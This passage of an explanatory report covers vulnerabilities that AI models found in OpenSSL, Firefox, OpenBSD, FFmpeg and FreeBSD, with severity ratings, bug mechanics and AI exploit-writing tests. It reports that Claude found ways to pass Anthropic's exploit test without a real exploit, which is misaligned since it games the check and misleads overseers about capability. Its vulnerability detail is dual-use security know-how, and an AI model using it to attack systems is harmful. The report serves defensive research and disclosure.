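According to AISLE, it began searching OpenSSL in August 2025 and found three flaws within eight days. OpenSSL published them on 30 September. On 27 January 2026 it published 12 more, crediting AISLE's researchers with all of them. A researcher from another firm, Metadust, had independently reported one of the 12 about a month after AISLE. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier repeats AISLE's claim to credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs with 2025 numbers.

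*OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) explains each rating. The developers examined only releases they still support, so a flaw is at least as old as the oldest affected release, which is shown below with its year.

| CVE | Error | Possible harm | Oldest affected release | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-15467 | An overlong value in an encrypted message overflows the stack | Crash, perhaps code execution | 3.0 (2021) | High |
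| 2025-11187 | An unchecked key length in a PKCS#12 file overflows the stack | Crash, perhaps code execution | 3.4 (2024) | Moderate |
| 2025-15468 | An unknown cipher arrives over a QUIC connection | Crash | 3.2 (2023) | Low |
| 2025-15469 | A command-line tool signs only the first 16 MB of a file | Undetected changes to the rest | 3.5 (2025) | Low |
| 2025-66199 | A compressed certificate makes the program reserve too much memory | Slow or unavailable service | 3.3 (2024) | Low |
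| 2025-68160 | An output filter writes past the end of a buffer | Usually a crash | 1.0.2 (2015) | Low |
| 2025-69418 | One cipher mode leaves the last 1–15 bytes unencrypted | Exposure of, or changes to, those bytes | 1.1.1 (2018) | Low |
| 2025-69419 | Converting a name in a PKCS#12 file writes one byte before a buffer | Memory corruption, perhaps a crash | 1.1.1 (2018) | Low |
| 2025-69420 | A timestamp response contains the wrong type of data | Crash | 1.1.1 (2018) | Low |
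| 2025-69421 | A PKCS#12 file lacks an expected value | Crash | 1.0.2 (2015) | Low |
| 2026-22795 | A PKCS#12 file contains the wrong type of data | Crash | 1.1.1 (2018) | Low |
| 2026-22796 | Signed PKCS#7 data contains the wrong type of data | Crash | 1.0.2 (2015) | Low |

AISLE dates some of the flaws to 1998, and it traces CVE-2026-22796 to SSLeay, the library from which OpenSSL grew. That flaw is among the least dangerous in the table, since it can only crash a program and affects functions that OpenSSL already advises developers not to use. The high-severity flaw is at least four years old, and the moderate one was about a year old when AISLE reported it.

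The two most severe flaws show how OpenSSL decides severity. Both let an attacker overflow a buffer on the stack and control the length of the data written. CVE-2025-15467 is in the code for CMS, a format that secure email uses for signed and encrypted messages. Some ciphers need an extra value that changes with each message, and the sender includes it in the message. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length, before checking whether the message was authentic. An attacker without a key could therefore cause the overflow by sending a message to any program that accepts such messages.

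CVE-2025-11187 is a similar mistake in the code for PKCS#12, a file format in which people store their own private keys. OpenSSL rated it lower, at moderate, almost entirely because programs seldom accept such files from strangers.

Outsiders rated the flaws slightly differently. heise's *OpenSSL*, an article on the German technology site, calls the worst flaw critical in its headline, one level above OpenSSL's own rating, and gives the PKCS#12 overflow a CVSS score of 6.1 (medium). The developers of Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript on servers, concluded that only three of the 12 affected it, with low to moderate severity, according to Vulners' *OpenSSL Security Advisory Assessment, January 2026* (2026). This roughly matches the table, since most of the 12 are in code for files and messages rather than the web connections OpenSSL is famous for securing. Of the two that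 involve connections, one affects only programs that call a particular function while using QUIC, a newer transport protocol, and the other lets an attacker waste about 22 megabytes of memory per connection.

Several of the low-rated flaws would be hard for a crash-seeking fuzzer to find because they don't crash the program. In one, the command-line tool signs only the first 16 MB of a file but reports success. In another, a cipher leaves a few bytes unencrypted. These flaws are better evidence of what a model can add than the missing checks that cause crashes. AISLE attributes the finds to the limits of human reviewers' time and attention, but it published no test of whether fuzzers could reach the faulty code. For the crashes, it is therefore unclear whether the model was better or just the first to look.

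The 12 CVEs also represent slightly fewer than 12 separate mistakes. In CVE-2025-69420, CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796, OpenSSL makes the same mistake of reading a value without first checking its data type. Each of the three places in the code received its own CVE, which is normal practice because each needs its own fix. The count excludes six other problems that AISLE reported, which received no CVE because OpenSSL fixed them before any release contained them. AISLE did not publish how many of its reports OpenSSL rejected.

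### Forty-three CVEs from about 400 reports

OpenSSL's April 2026 release fixed seven flaws, five of them found by AISLE, bringing the firm's total to 20 over three releases. AISLE says OpenSSL adopted its fixes for 10 of the 20. A wider range of people found the flaws fixed in June. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the project's public list, credits at least seven of them to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, alone or with others, and two to AISLE's researchers. University groups, Tencent, Palo Alto Networks and individuals found others. The list doesn't record which finders used AI.

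OpenSSL gave low severity ratings to two of Gaynor's finds that sound alarming. CVE-2026-42770 lets a malicious partner in a key exchange work out the victim's private key after a small number of attempts, but OpenSSL thought few real systems used the affected kind of key in the vulnerable way. CVE-2026-42768 allows an attack that the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998, in which an attacker sends many altered messages and learns from the error codes how to decrypt a real one. OpenSSL knew of no application that exposed this flaw to a remote attacker. Both attacks are old, and Gaynor noticed that OpenSSL's code still allowed them in certain functions.

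OpenSSL wrote in Infosecurity Magazine that over 12 months it received a little over 400 vulnerability reports and published 43 CVEs, roughly one for every ten reports. These figures cover all reports, not only those made with AI. The project received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025, and as many as 70 a month by the time of the article.

OpenSSL does not break down the nine in ten reports that did not lead to a new CVE. Some were wrong, and others were correct but described bugs with little effect on security or problems the project already knew about. Duplicates also lower the ratio of CVEs to reports. CVE-2026-35188, a moderate-severity memory error from June, is credited to three finders, at the University of Illinois, AISLE and Nvidia. If each of them reported it separately, three accurate reports produced a single CVE. Tarreau said that duplicates from people using similar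 tools now appear on the Linux kernel's list every day, which had never happened before.

Most of the maintainers' work on vulnerability reports goes into those that don't become CVEs. An engineer has to read each one, try to reproduce it and answer it. OpenSSL says that proving a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

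## The Firefox flaws found with Claude

If a test case makes the Firefox web browser misuse memory, its developer, Mozilla, assumes that an attacker with enough skill and time could exploit the error, and fixes it. Mozilla mostly doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, whereas OpenSSL's engineers try to do so for every flaw reported to them. Mozilla's two totals for flaws found with Anthropic's Claude models are both based on this policy. It fixed 22 such vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 in February 2026, and 271 in Firefox 150 that April.

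### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox 148

By late 2025 a predecessor of Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce nearly all the known flaws in CyberGym, a standard benchmark, so Anthropic built a harder test from old Firefox vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them. Some of these flaws might have been in its training data, so the team asked it to look for unreported ones in the current version of Firefox. The Hacker News (2026) dates this first search to two weeks in January 2026.

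The team began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs that websites send to the browser. After 20 minutes Claude reported a use-after-free. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues repeated the check. The team then sent Mozilla a report with a patch that Claude had written. By then Claude had produced 50 more distinct inputs that crashed the engine.

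Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash by hand first. The team extended the search to nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports. Claude had access to what the team calls a task verifier, a tool that checks whether the model's attempt worked, so it could drop a wrong theory and try another. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mozilla confirmed all 112 as true positives, which they credit to AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches illegal memory accesses.

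A true positive here is a real bug, whether or not it affects security. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* divides the 112 reports into 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs, so about one report in five described a vulnerability. That is nearly twice the share that curl found in Anthropic's 45 reports in November, though the two projects define vulnerabilities differently. Some of the less serious Firefox findings were assertion failures of the kind that fuzzers also find.

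Mozilla (2026) lists the 22 vulnerabilities under separate CVEs in its security advisory for Firefox 148, which has 51 entries. Mozilla rated 14 high severity, seven moderate and one low. Thirteen are use-after-free errors, and nine are in the JavaScript engine or its support for WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. Mozilla's ratings are more credible than FuzzingBrain's ratings of its own finds, because Anthropic, not Mozilla, found these flaws.

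The Firefox project, though well staffed, had to reorganise to handle the reports. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead described the work as "sort of an incident response" in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview and Firefox 150

Mozilla ran the second search itself. It had tried language models before, asking GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report flaws, but there were too many false alarms. After fixing Anthropic's first findings, Mozilla built a new system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how it works:

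1. Mozilla chooses files or functions to examine, using engineers' judgement and automated signals.
2. It starts many copies of the model on temporary virtual machines and gives each a target file. The core instruction is that this code contains a bug, and that the model should find it and build a test case.
3. The model writes test cases and runs them to check its theories.
4. The system compares the findings with known bugs and removes duplicates.
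5. Engineers assess each remaining bug, write a patch and review it.

The instruction in step 2 encourages the model to invent bugs, because it states that there is a bug whether or not one exists. Step 3 filters out the invented ones, because an imaginary bug doesn't produce a working test case. Heelan had to separate real bugs from imaginary ones himself when he read o3's reports on ksmbd.

Mozilla first used the system with Opus 4.6, then switched to Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave it early access. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced the 271 fixes on 21 April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

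Mozilla both found and rated the flaws in this round, so the total has had less outside scrutiny than the earlier 22. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, but it published 12 from different parts of the browser, a selection it called "somewhat arbitrary". These reports can show what the system is capable of, but not what a typical find looks like.

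### How 271 bugs came to share three CVEs

| | Firefox 148, Opus 4.6 | Firefox 150, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| High | 14 | 180 |
| Moderate | 7 | 80 |
| Low | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 271 |
| CVEs | 22, one for each flaw | 3, shared with 45 other bugs |

The newer system found about twelve times as many flaws, but the mix of severity ratings hardly changed. Mozilla rated 64% of the flaws high in the first round and 66% in the second.

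The number of CVEs fell because Mozilla gives outside reports their own identifiers but groups the bugs that its staff find. Firefox 150 has three such groups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs, for a total of 316. The 45 that Mythos did not find came from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.

The Firefox 150 advisory (Mozilla, 2026) lists 43 entries, only three of which credit Claude, one rated high and two moderate. Those three came from reports that Anthropic had sent a couple of months earlier, not from the Mythos search. The three groups credit Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team. Someone who counted only CVEs would therefore wrongly conclude that Claude's contribution had dropped from 22 flaws to three.

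Grouping may also affect a comparison that Anthropic made in March. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that the first 14 high-severity flaws were almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 70. If they counted CVEs, they counted each group of bugs as one flaw. Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, but that includes every level of severity.

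The groups also give some idea of the flaws' age. Mozilla maintains versions of Firefox, called ESR, for organisations that don't want frequent updates. The group of 55 affected ESR 115, from July 2023, and the group of 107 affected ESR 140, from June 2025. About half of the 316 bugs had therefore probably been in users' browsers for at least ten months. The remaining 154 may be more recent, or Mozilla may have decided not to fix them in the older versions. They were all in Firefox 149, so they had reached ordinary users, unlike the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found in 2024.

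### What Mozilla means by "high"

Mozilla's severity levels depend mostly on what the victim has to do. A flaw is high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A critical flaw is technically the same, but is already public or being used by attackers. A flaw is moderate if it would otherwise be high but requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Low-severity flaws are annoyances, such as a crash that does no damage.

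Mozilla says it generally doesn't build exploits to find out whether an attacker could use a bug. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access, engineers rate the flaw as high severity. This keeps them from dismissing a dangerous flaw by mistake and leaves them more time to fix bugs.

A high rating from Mozilla is therefore stronger evidence that an attacker can reach a flaw than that they can exploit it. OpenSSL and curl often give a memory error a low rating because few programs use the faulty code in the dangerous way. That reasoning seldom applies to a browser, which routinely runs untrusted code. But most of Mozilla's 180 high ratings came without an account of how an attacker could run code, which curl did provide for CVE-2026-92392, a flaw it also rated high.

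Findings that meet Mozilla's rule are also harder to dispute. curl's team could reject three of Mythos's findings by pointing to the documentation, but an illegal memory access is an error regardless of the documentation.

### Why one flaw is rarely enough

Firefox runs each website in its own sandboxed process, and a more privileged parent process handles sensitive operations. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine can run code only inside that site's process. To take over the browser, the attacker needs at least one more flaw, usually in the parent process or in the messages between the two. Grinstead told Axios that exploiting the 22 flaws from the first round would have required combining them with others.

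Some of the flaws from the second round belong to the later stages of such an attack. Four of the 12 reports that Mozilla opened describe attacks that start from a website process the attacker has already taken over, and a fifth describes an escape from a separate sandbox that Firefox puts around some outside libraries. When the model looks for a way out of the process sandbox, Mozilla lets it alter Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandboxed process. This imitates an attacker who already controls that process, and Mozilla's bug bounty has similar rules. The resulting test case demonstrates a real hole in the sandbox, but a malicious website couldn't use it without first taking over the process.

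One of the four depends on another flaw in a different way. An attacker who controlled a website process could send any image to the parent process, which would decode it. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw, which Mozilla calls "hypothetical".

Firefox's defences also stopped some of the model's attacks. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with JavaScript prototypes in the parent process. Prototypes are shared templates that give objects their default behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing them so that code can't change them. Mozilla's logs show that the model tried this route many times and failed.

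These flaws could still do harm. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in an unnamed browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Firefox 149 had flaws both in website processes and in the sandbox around them, so a well-equipped attacker who had found them first would have had many to combine.

### Writing exploits with the defences off

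Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn the Firefox flaws into exploits. It gave Opus 4.6 the bugs from the first round and asked it to use them to read and write a file on the target machine, which code from a web page must never be able to do. The model succeeded twice in about 350 attempts, at a total cost of roughly $4,000. Anthropic estimated that finding the flaws had cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them.

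Both successes were against a weakened target. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude attacked a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, running outside the browser with no sandbox and some other security features removed. It says Firefox's full defences would have been effective against these exploits. Claude also found ways to pass the test without a real exploit, so the researchers had to tighten the test several times.

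One of the exploits used CVE-2026-2796, which Mozilla had rated high severity. The JavaScript engine had a shortcut that let one WebAssembly module call another's function without checking that both expected the same type of data. Anthropic suspects that this flaw was unusually easy to exploit because doing so didn't require careful arrangement of memory or a second flaw. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, failed the same test.

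Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts. The 181 are successful attempts, not separate Firefox flaws. *Firefox 147*, a page in a third-party digest of Anthropic's technical report on the model, gives the set-up and more detailed results. The models received 50 categories of crash and made five attempts on each, 250 in all.

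| Model | Full or partial success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Mythos Preview, without the two easiest flaws | 85.2% | 4.4% |

The 72.4% in the table is 181 of 250 attempts, which matches Anthropic's figure. According to *Section 3*, another page of the digest, almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. In many attempts, the model must therefore have switched from the crash it started with to an easier one, as Opus 4.6 had done with CVE-2026-2796. Without the two easiest flaws, the number of full successes fell to about 11. Across all its attempts, Mythos Preview used four different flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 used one.

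This test is the best public evidence on how many of the first-round flaws were exploitable, and only a few appear to have been, even with the main defences off. However, a flaw that a model failed to exploit in five attempts may still be exploitable, and newer models are improving. Anthropic says in a September 2026 report that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on this test and most of Anthropic's other security tests. There is no comparable test of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150.

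### Why fuzzers and reviewers missed them

Mozilla has fuzzed Firefox extensively and reviewed its code for decades, so a lack of earlier scrutiny is a less likely explanation for why these flaws went unfound than it was for some of the AI Cyber Challenge projects. Mozilla gives two main reasons. Fuzzing covers the code unevenly because some parts of the browser are harder to fuzz than others. Skilled researchers can find what fuzzers miss by reasoning through the source code, but they are few and the work is slow.

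Fuzzing covers the sandbox badly. To test it, a fuzzer has to imitate a website process that an attacker controls and send messages that an ordinary process never would. Mozilla has developed techniques for this with some success, but says AI analysis covers sandbox flaws much more thoroughly. With the image-decoding flaw, for example, nothing crashes when the parent process decodes the image, so the model had to notice that the image could come from a process the parent shouldn't trust.

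Other flaws appear only under a combination of conditions that random changes would seldom produce. A 15-year-old bug in the code for `<legend>`, which labels part of a web form, depends on how deeply functions are nested, extra properties attached to an object and when Firefox cleans up unused memory. A 20-year-old bug was in XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. If a lookup function triggers itself at the wrong moment, Firefox enlarges a table and frees the old copy while still keeping a pointer into that copy.

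The simplest example is a flaw in how Firefox handles HTML tables. A cell with the setting `rowspan=0` stretches over all the remaining rows. Firefox normally caps the number of rows a cell can cover, but this value bypassed the cap, so with more than 65,535 rows the count no longer fit in the 16 bits Firefox reserves for it. The test case is extremely small, yet fuzzers missed the flaw for years. A fuzzer might well generate `rowspan=0`, but it is unlikely to add tens of thousands of rows as well.

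One of the 12 bugs was in a compiler inside the JavaScript engine, in code that both Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. Like Big Sleep's SANM find, this bug is good evidence that a model can find what fuzzing misses, because the fuzzers had run the code. Mozilla also says Opus 4.6 found classes of logic errors that the company's fuzzers had not uncovered.

The kinds of error were familiar to human experts, however. Mozilla says it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and presents this as good news because it suggests that defenders won't face flaws people can't understand. The research institute Epoch AI, which examined whether the claims for Mythos were exaggerated, also notes that the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability in Firefox. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* argues that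 the number is striking because the bugs weren't exotic, as no human team could have found so many so fast.

### Doubts about the 271 figure

Mozilla's announcement came two weeks after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether the model was a turning point for hacking or a fairly normal improvement that Anthropic was hyping.

The most concrete doubt was about the count, because readers who checked the advisory found 43 CVEs, not 271. Mozilla replied by publishing the number of bugs in each group and the split by severity of 180, 80 and 11. That explains the difference convincingly, and the 12 opened reports make it hard to believe that the count was padded with trivial bugs. It is still unclear whether Mozilla was right to call them all "vulnerabilities" in its April announcement. In its later post, Mozilla mostly called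 them "bugs". By Mozilla's definition, the 11 low-rated bugs are far from harming users, and calling the other 260 vulnerabilities assumes that someone could exploit them.

Mozilla also overstated how unusual these flaws were. It wrote that a single such bug in a well-defended program would have been "red-alert in 2025". Mozilla was fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month that year, and Anthropic's comparison implies that more than 70 of the year's flaws were rated high.

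Sceptics also questioned the comparison between the models, since the two searches used different methods. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 for two weeks from outside Mozilla, while Mozilla ran Mythos Preview in a system its engineers had spent weeks refining. Mozilla attributes the rise to both better models and better techniques, and says it found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 in the same system. It published no test of the two models under the same conditions, so nobody can say how much of the twelvefold rise is due to Mythos.

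Mozilla's figures for April show how much the whole system added. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, and The Decoder gives the previous record as 76, in March. Besides the 271 credited to Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 internally. Mozilla says roughly a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same system, and a third from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters.

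Mozilla concluded in April that the defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". In May it conceded that it had not yet found them all, and by then it had shipped more fixes in two updates to Firefox 150. People outside the project were still finding flaws. The Firefox 150 advisory credits 35 CVEs to reporters other than Anthropic and Mozilla's fuzzing team, and Mozilla rated eight of them high severity.

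## Decades-old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described in detail a few of the flaws the model had found. The best known are a 27-year-old error in the network code of OpenBSD, a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg's video decoder and a 17-year-old error in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD. OpenBSD and FreeBSD are free operating systems. OpenBSD is known for its security and often runs firewalls and routers.

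These three flaws are not a representative sample of what the model found. Carlini and colleagues could discuss only flaws that developers had already fixed, fewer than 1% of the total, and they picked interesting ones. But they say the exploits they could publish were the simplest they had.

| | OpenBSD | FFmpeg | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code since | 1998 | 2010 | 2008 |
| What an attacker gains | A crash of the whole machine | A crash of the program, and a few bytes written outside a buffer | Full control of the machine |
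| Main condition | The machine answers TCP connections | The program decodes the attacker's video | The server shares files and has an optional login module loaded |
| Project's rating | "Reliability fix" | None published | High, according to Anthropic |
| Search | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 | Several hours, no price given |

### How Anthropic searched

Anthropic used one set-up for all three projects. The model ran in Claude Code on an isolated system that held the program and its source code. The search went as follows:

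1. The model ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file of constants would get a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet would get a 5.
2. Separate copies of the model each started on a different file, working down from the top of the ranking. The prompt was a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability.
3. Each copy read the code, formed theories and ran the program to test them.
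4. A final copy received each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to matter.

Professional reviewers then checked the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

People chose the projects and designed the search, but Carlini and colleagues say nobody intervened after the first prompt in any of the three cases. Heelan had steered o3 more heavily in his search of ksmbd. The prices appear to cover only model use, not the researchers' and reviewers' time.

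Anthropic's researchers focused on memory errors, partly because a tool can confirm them automatically and partly because developers had audited these programs so often that the trivial errors were mostly gone.

### OpenBSD's network code

Computers that communicate over TCP, the protocol beneath most internet traffic, number the bytes they send. If some go missing on the way, the receiver can use an option called selective acknowledgement (SACK) to report which later bytes did arrive, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. When OpenBSD is the sender, its kernel keeps a list of the gaps. The flaw combines two mistakes in the code that updates this list:

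- The kernel checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but it didn't check the start. On its own this is usually harmless.
- When the kernel added a new gap to the end of the list, it assumed that the list was not empty. One report should never be able to remove the last gap and add a new one, because its start would have to come both before that gap and after the highest byte reported so far.

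TCP's sequence numbers wrap around to zero when they reach their limit. If a starting number lies far enough outside the plausible range, OpenBSD's arithmetic overflows and the number appears to be both earlier and later than the others. The kernel then empties the list, tries to attach a new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and crashes.

OpenBSD's small patch (2026) adds two checks, one on the start of the range and one that the list still has an entry. In a comment beside the second check, a programmer states that the last entry is "not NULL", meaning that it always exists, but the flaw broke that assumption.

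OpenBSD described the flaw in one line, saying that invalid packets "could crash the kernel". bluhm (2026), in *OpenBSD Errata*, announced the fix on 20 March, though the patch file for version 7.8 is dated 25 March. Either way, users could install it about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, reports that the project classed it as a reliability fix, not a security fix.

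That label is normal for OpenBSD. The project also listed its patch for a denial-of-service flaw in an XML library that had three CVEs as a reliability fix, but it listed a set of changes that prevented an out-of-bounds read as a security fix. It seems to treat errors that can only crash a machine as less serious.

CVSS scores a crash that a stranger can cause over a network at 7.5, which is high. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could crash machines repeatedly and might bring down company networks. That is a serious problem for anyone whose firewall runs OpenBSD, so the label "reliability fix" understates the flaw. But an attacker can't use the flaw to read data or run code, and Plura thinks it has probably never been used in an attack.

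Plura also suggests why testing missed the flaw. A test would have had to produce a range starting about two billion positions away from the real data, which a fuzzer choosing random numbers would rarely do, while the list of gaps was in the right state. A human reader would have had to connect two mistakes that each look harmless, one of them next to a reassuring comment. Neither Plura nor Anthropic reports how much anyone had fuzzed this code, so the flaw's age is better evidence that careful readers missed it than that fuzzers did.

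The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A fairer figure is the $20,000 spent on all 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The most serious flaw found in all those runs was this crash, which reflects fairly well on OpenBSD.

### FFmpeg's video decoder

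FFmpeg's flaw is in its decoder for H.264, one of the most widely used video formats. An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Each table entry has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mean "no slice". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and the code set no limit on it.

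Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so the mismatch doesn't matter. But if an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number that means "no slice". The decoder then treats a block beyond the edge of the picture as part of the current slice and writes a few bytes outside its buffer.

The number's double meaning dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the H.264 decoder, but it became dangerous only after they reorganised the code in 2010. Anthropic counted the flaw's age from 2010, which gives the lower figure.

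Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the FFmpeg flaw is not critical and would be challenging to turn into a working exploit. FFmpeg does not appear to have published a severity rating. Neither this flaw nor the one in OpenBSD is among the CVEs that Anthropic (2026) listed on its disclosure dashboard in early November.

remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph*, a mirror of FFmpeg's change log, shows the fix among changes dated 15 March 2026. Carlini wrote it himself, and it rejects any frame with too many slices. FFmpeg's developers, who had asked Google for patches and not just bug reports, could hardly complain about this one.

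The FFmpeg flaw is better evidence than OpenBSD's that fuzzing misses some kinds of flaws. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, and researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz such software. The decoder runs nearly the same code for the third slice as for the 65,535th, so code coverage doesn't guide a fuzzer to the flaw, as with the SQLite flaw of 2024. A file with that many slices is probably also larger than most fuzzers would try. The Firefox flaw, which takes more than 65,535 table rows to trigger, survived for the same reason. A model that reads the code only has to detect that a counter can grow larger than the table can record.

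Carlini and colleagues say this points to a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier methods. That is reasonable as a comparison with fuzzers, but it goes too far as a comparison with human reviewers, because programmers have known about mismatched number sizes for decades and one of them could have spotted this flaw.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg also found other flaws, including more in the decoders for H.264, H.265 and AV1, and FFmpeg fixed three of these in version 8.1. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* records a different flaw, in FFmpeg's subtitle handling, that reads one byte before the start of a buffer. Claude rated it critical, the outside security firm that reviewed it rated it medium, and the maintainers gave no rating.

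### FreeBSD's file-sharing service

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is by far the most serious of the three and also the simplest. FreeBSD can share folders over a network through NFS (Network File System), and an optional kernel module lets an NFS server check its users' logins with Kerberos. To verify the signature on each packet, the module copied part of the packet into a 128-byte buffer on the stack. Only 96 bytes of the buffer were free, but the module accepted up to 400. An attacker could therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer before the module had checked the signature.

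The error dates from the module's first version in November 2008, and all supported releases of FreeBSD contained it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* includes Carlini's email to the developers, in which he found it odd that such a flaw had lasted 17 years. He was "like 99% sure" that he was right but worried he had missed something obvious. Anthropic sent the report on 19 March 2026, and FreeBSD released a fix within a week. Anthropic had proposed a larger buffer, but markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, fixed the kernel by adding a length check.

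Unlike the other two flaws, this one came with a working exploit that gives the attacker complete control of the server. Mythos Preview wrote it after Anthropic added one request to the usual prompt, for exploits so that the team could report the worst flaws first. The researchers tested it from another machine against a normal FreeBSD 14.4 kernel.

Two defences that often stop this kind of attack were missing. The compiler adds a check for overwritten stack memory only to functions with certain kinds of buffer, and this buffer was of another kind. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at a predictable address. Carlini and colleagues admit that from reading the code alone they might have assumed the first defence applied and dismissed the flaw as unexploitable. This is a good reason to test exploits before rating a flaw's severity, which Mozilla mostly doesn't do.

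The same model did much worse against Linux. It found many memory errors in the kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a remote takeover, because Linux has more layers of defence. It did combine flaws to let a user who already had an account on a machine take full control of it.

Anthropic overstated who was exposed. In the announcement, Carlini and colleagues write that the flaw lets anyone take over "a machine running NFS". But a server is vulnerable only if the Kerberos module is loaded, and Carlini described that module as non-standard in his email to FreeBSD. The attacker must also be able to send packets to the server, which a firewall may prevent. FreeBSD (2026) adds that other programs that use a related library could be vulnerable, but it knew of none in the system it ships.

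FreeBSD was inconsistent about whether the attacker needs to log in. Its advisory says a client can trigger the overflow without logging in, but attributes kernel code execution to "an authenticated user". In the note on the fix, markj writes that an unauthenticated user could obtain remote code execution. Anthropic's researchers took over the machine without an account on it, which supports markj's statement.

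Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4747* gives a score of 8.8, which is what the CVSS formula produces if the attacker needs an ordinary account. Without that condition, the score would be 9.8, which is critical. FreeBSD's advisory gives no severity level, but Anthropic reports that both Claude and the maintainer rated the flaw high. High seems about right in practice because the module is optional, though CVSS rules require scorers to assume that it is loaded.

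Servers that have not installed the fix are at real risk. NIST's *CVE-2026-4747* entry links to exploit code that a third party has published.

This flaw probably lasted so long because few people looked at the code, not because finding it took subtle reasoning. A fuzzer would need a harness that sets up a Kerberos session, which Doyensec had considered impractical for ksmbd. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such code because they assume somebody has already checked it, whereas a model can be run on every important file. If they are right, the model's advantage here was thoroughness. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post by a reader who had been sceptical of Mythos, makes a similar point, that human researchers missing these flaws is more surprising than a model finding them.

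### Which model found the FreeBSD flaw

Nicholas Carlini has confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747. FreeBSD credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude", without naming a version, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, an article on the security blog flyingpenguin, raised the possibility that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaw, because Carlini had reported more than 500 flaws with that model in February. The article acknowledges his confirmation.

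The article also claims that Opus 4.6 can reproduce the exploit in four hours. Carlini and colleagues cite an outside company that got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need. In both accounts, Opus 4.6 started from a flaw that somebody had already found.

### Small models and the same code

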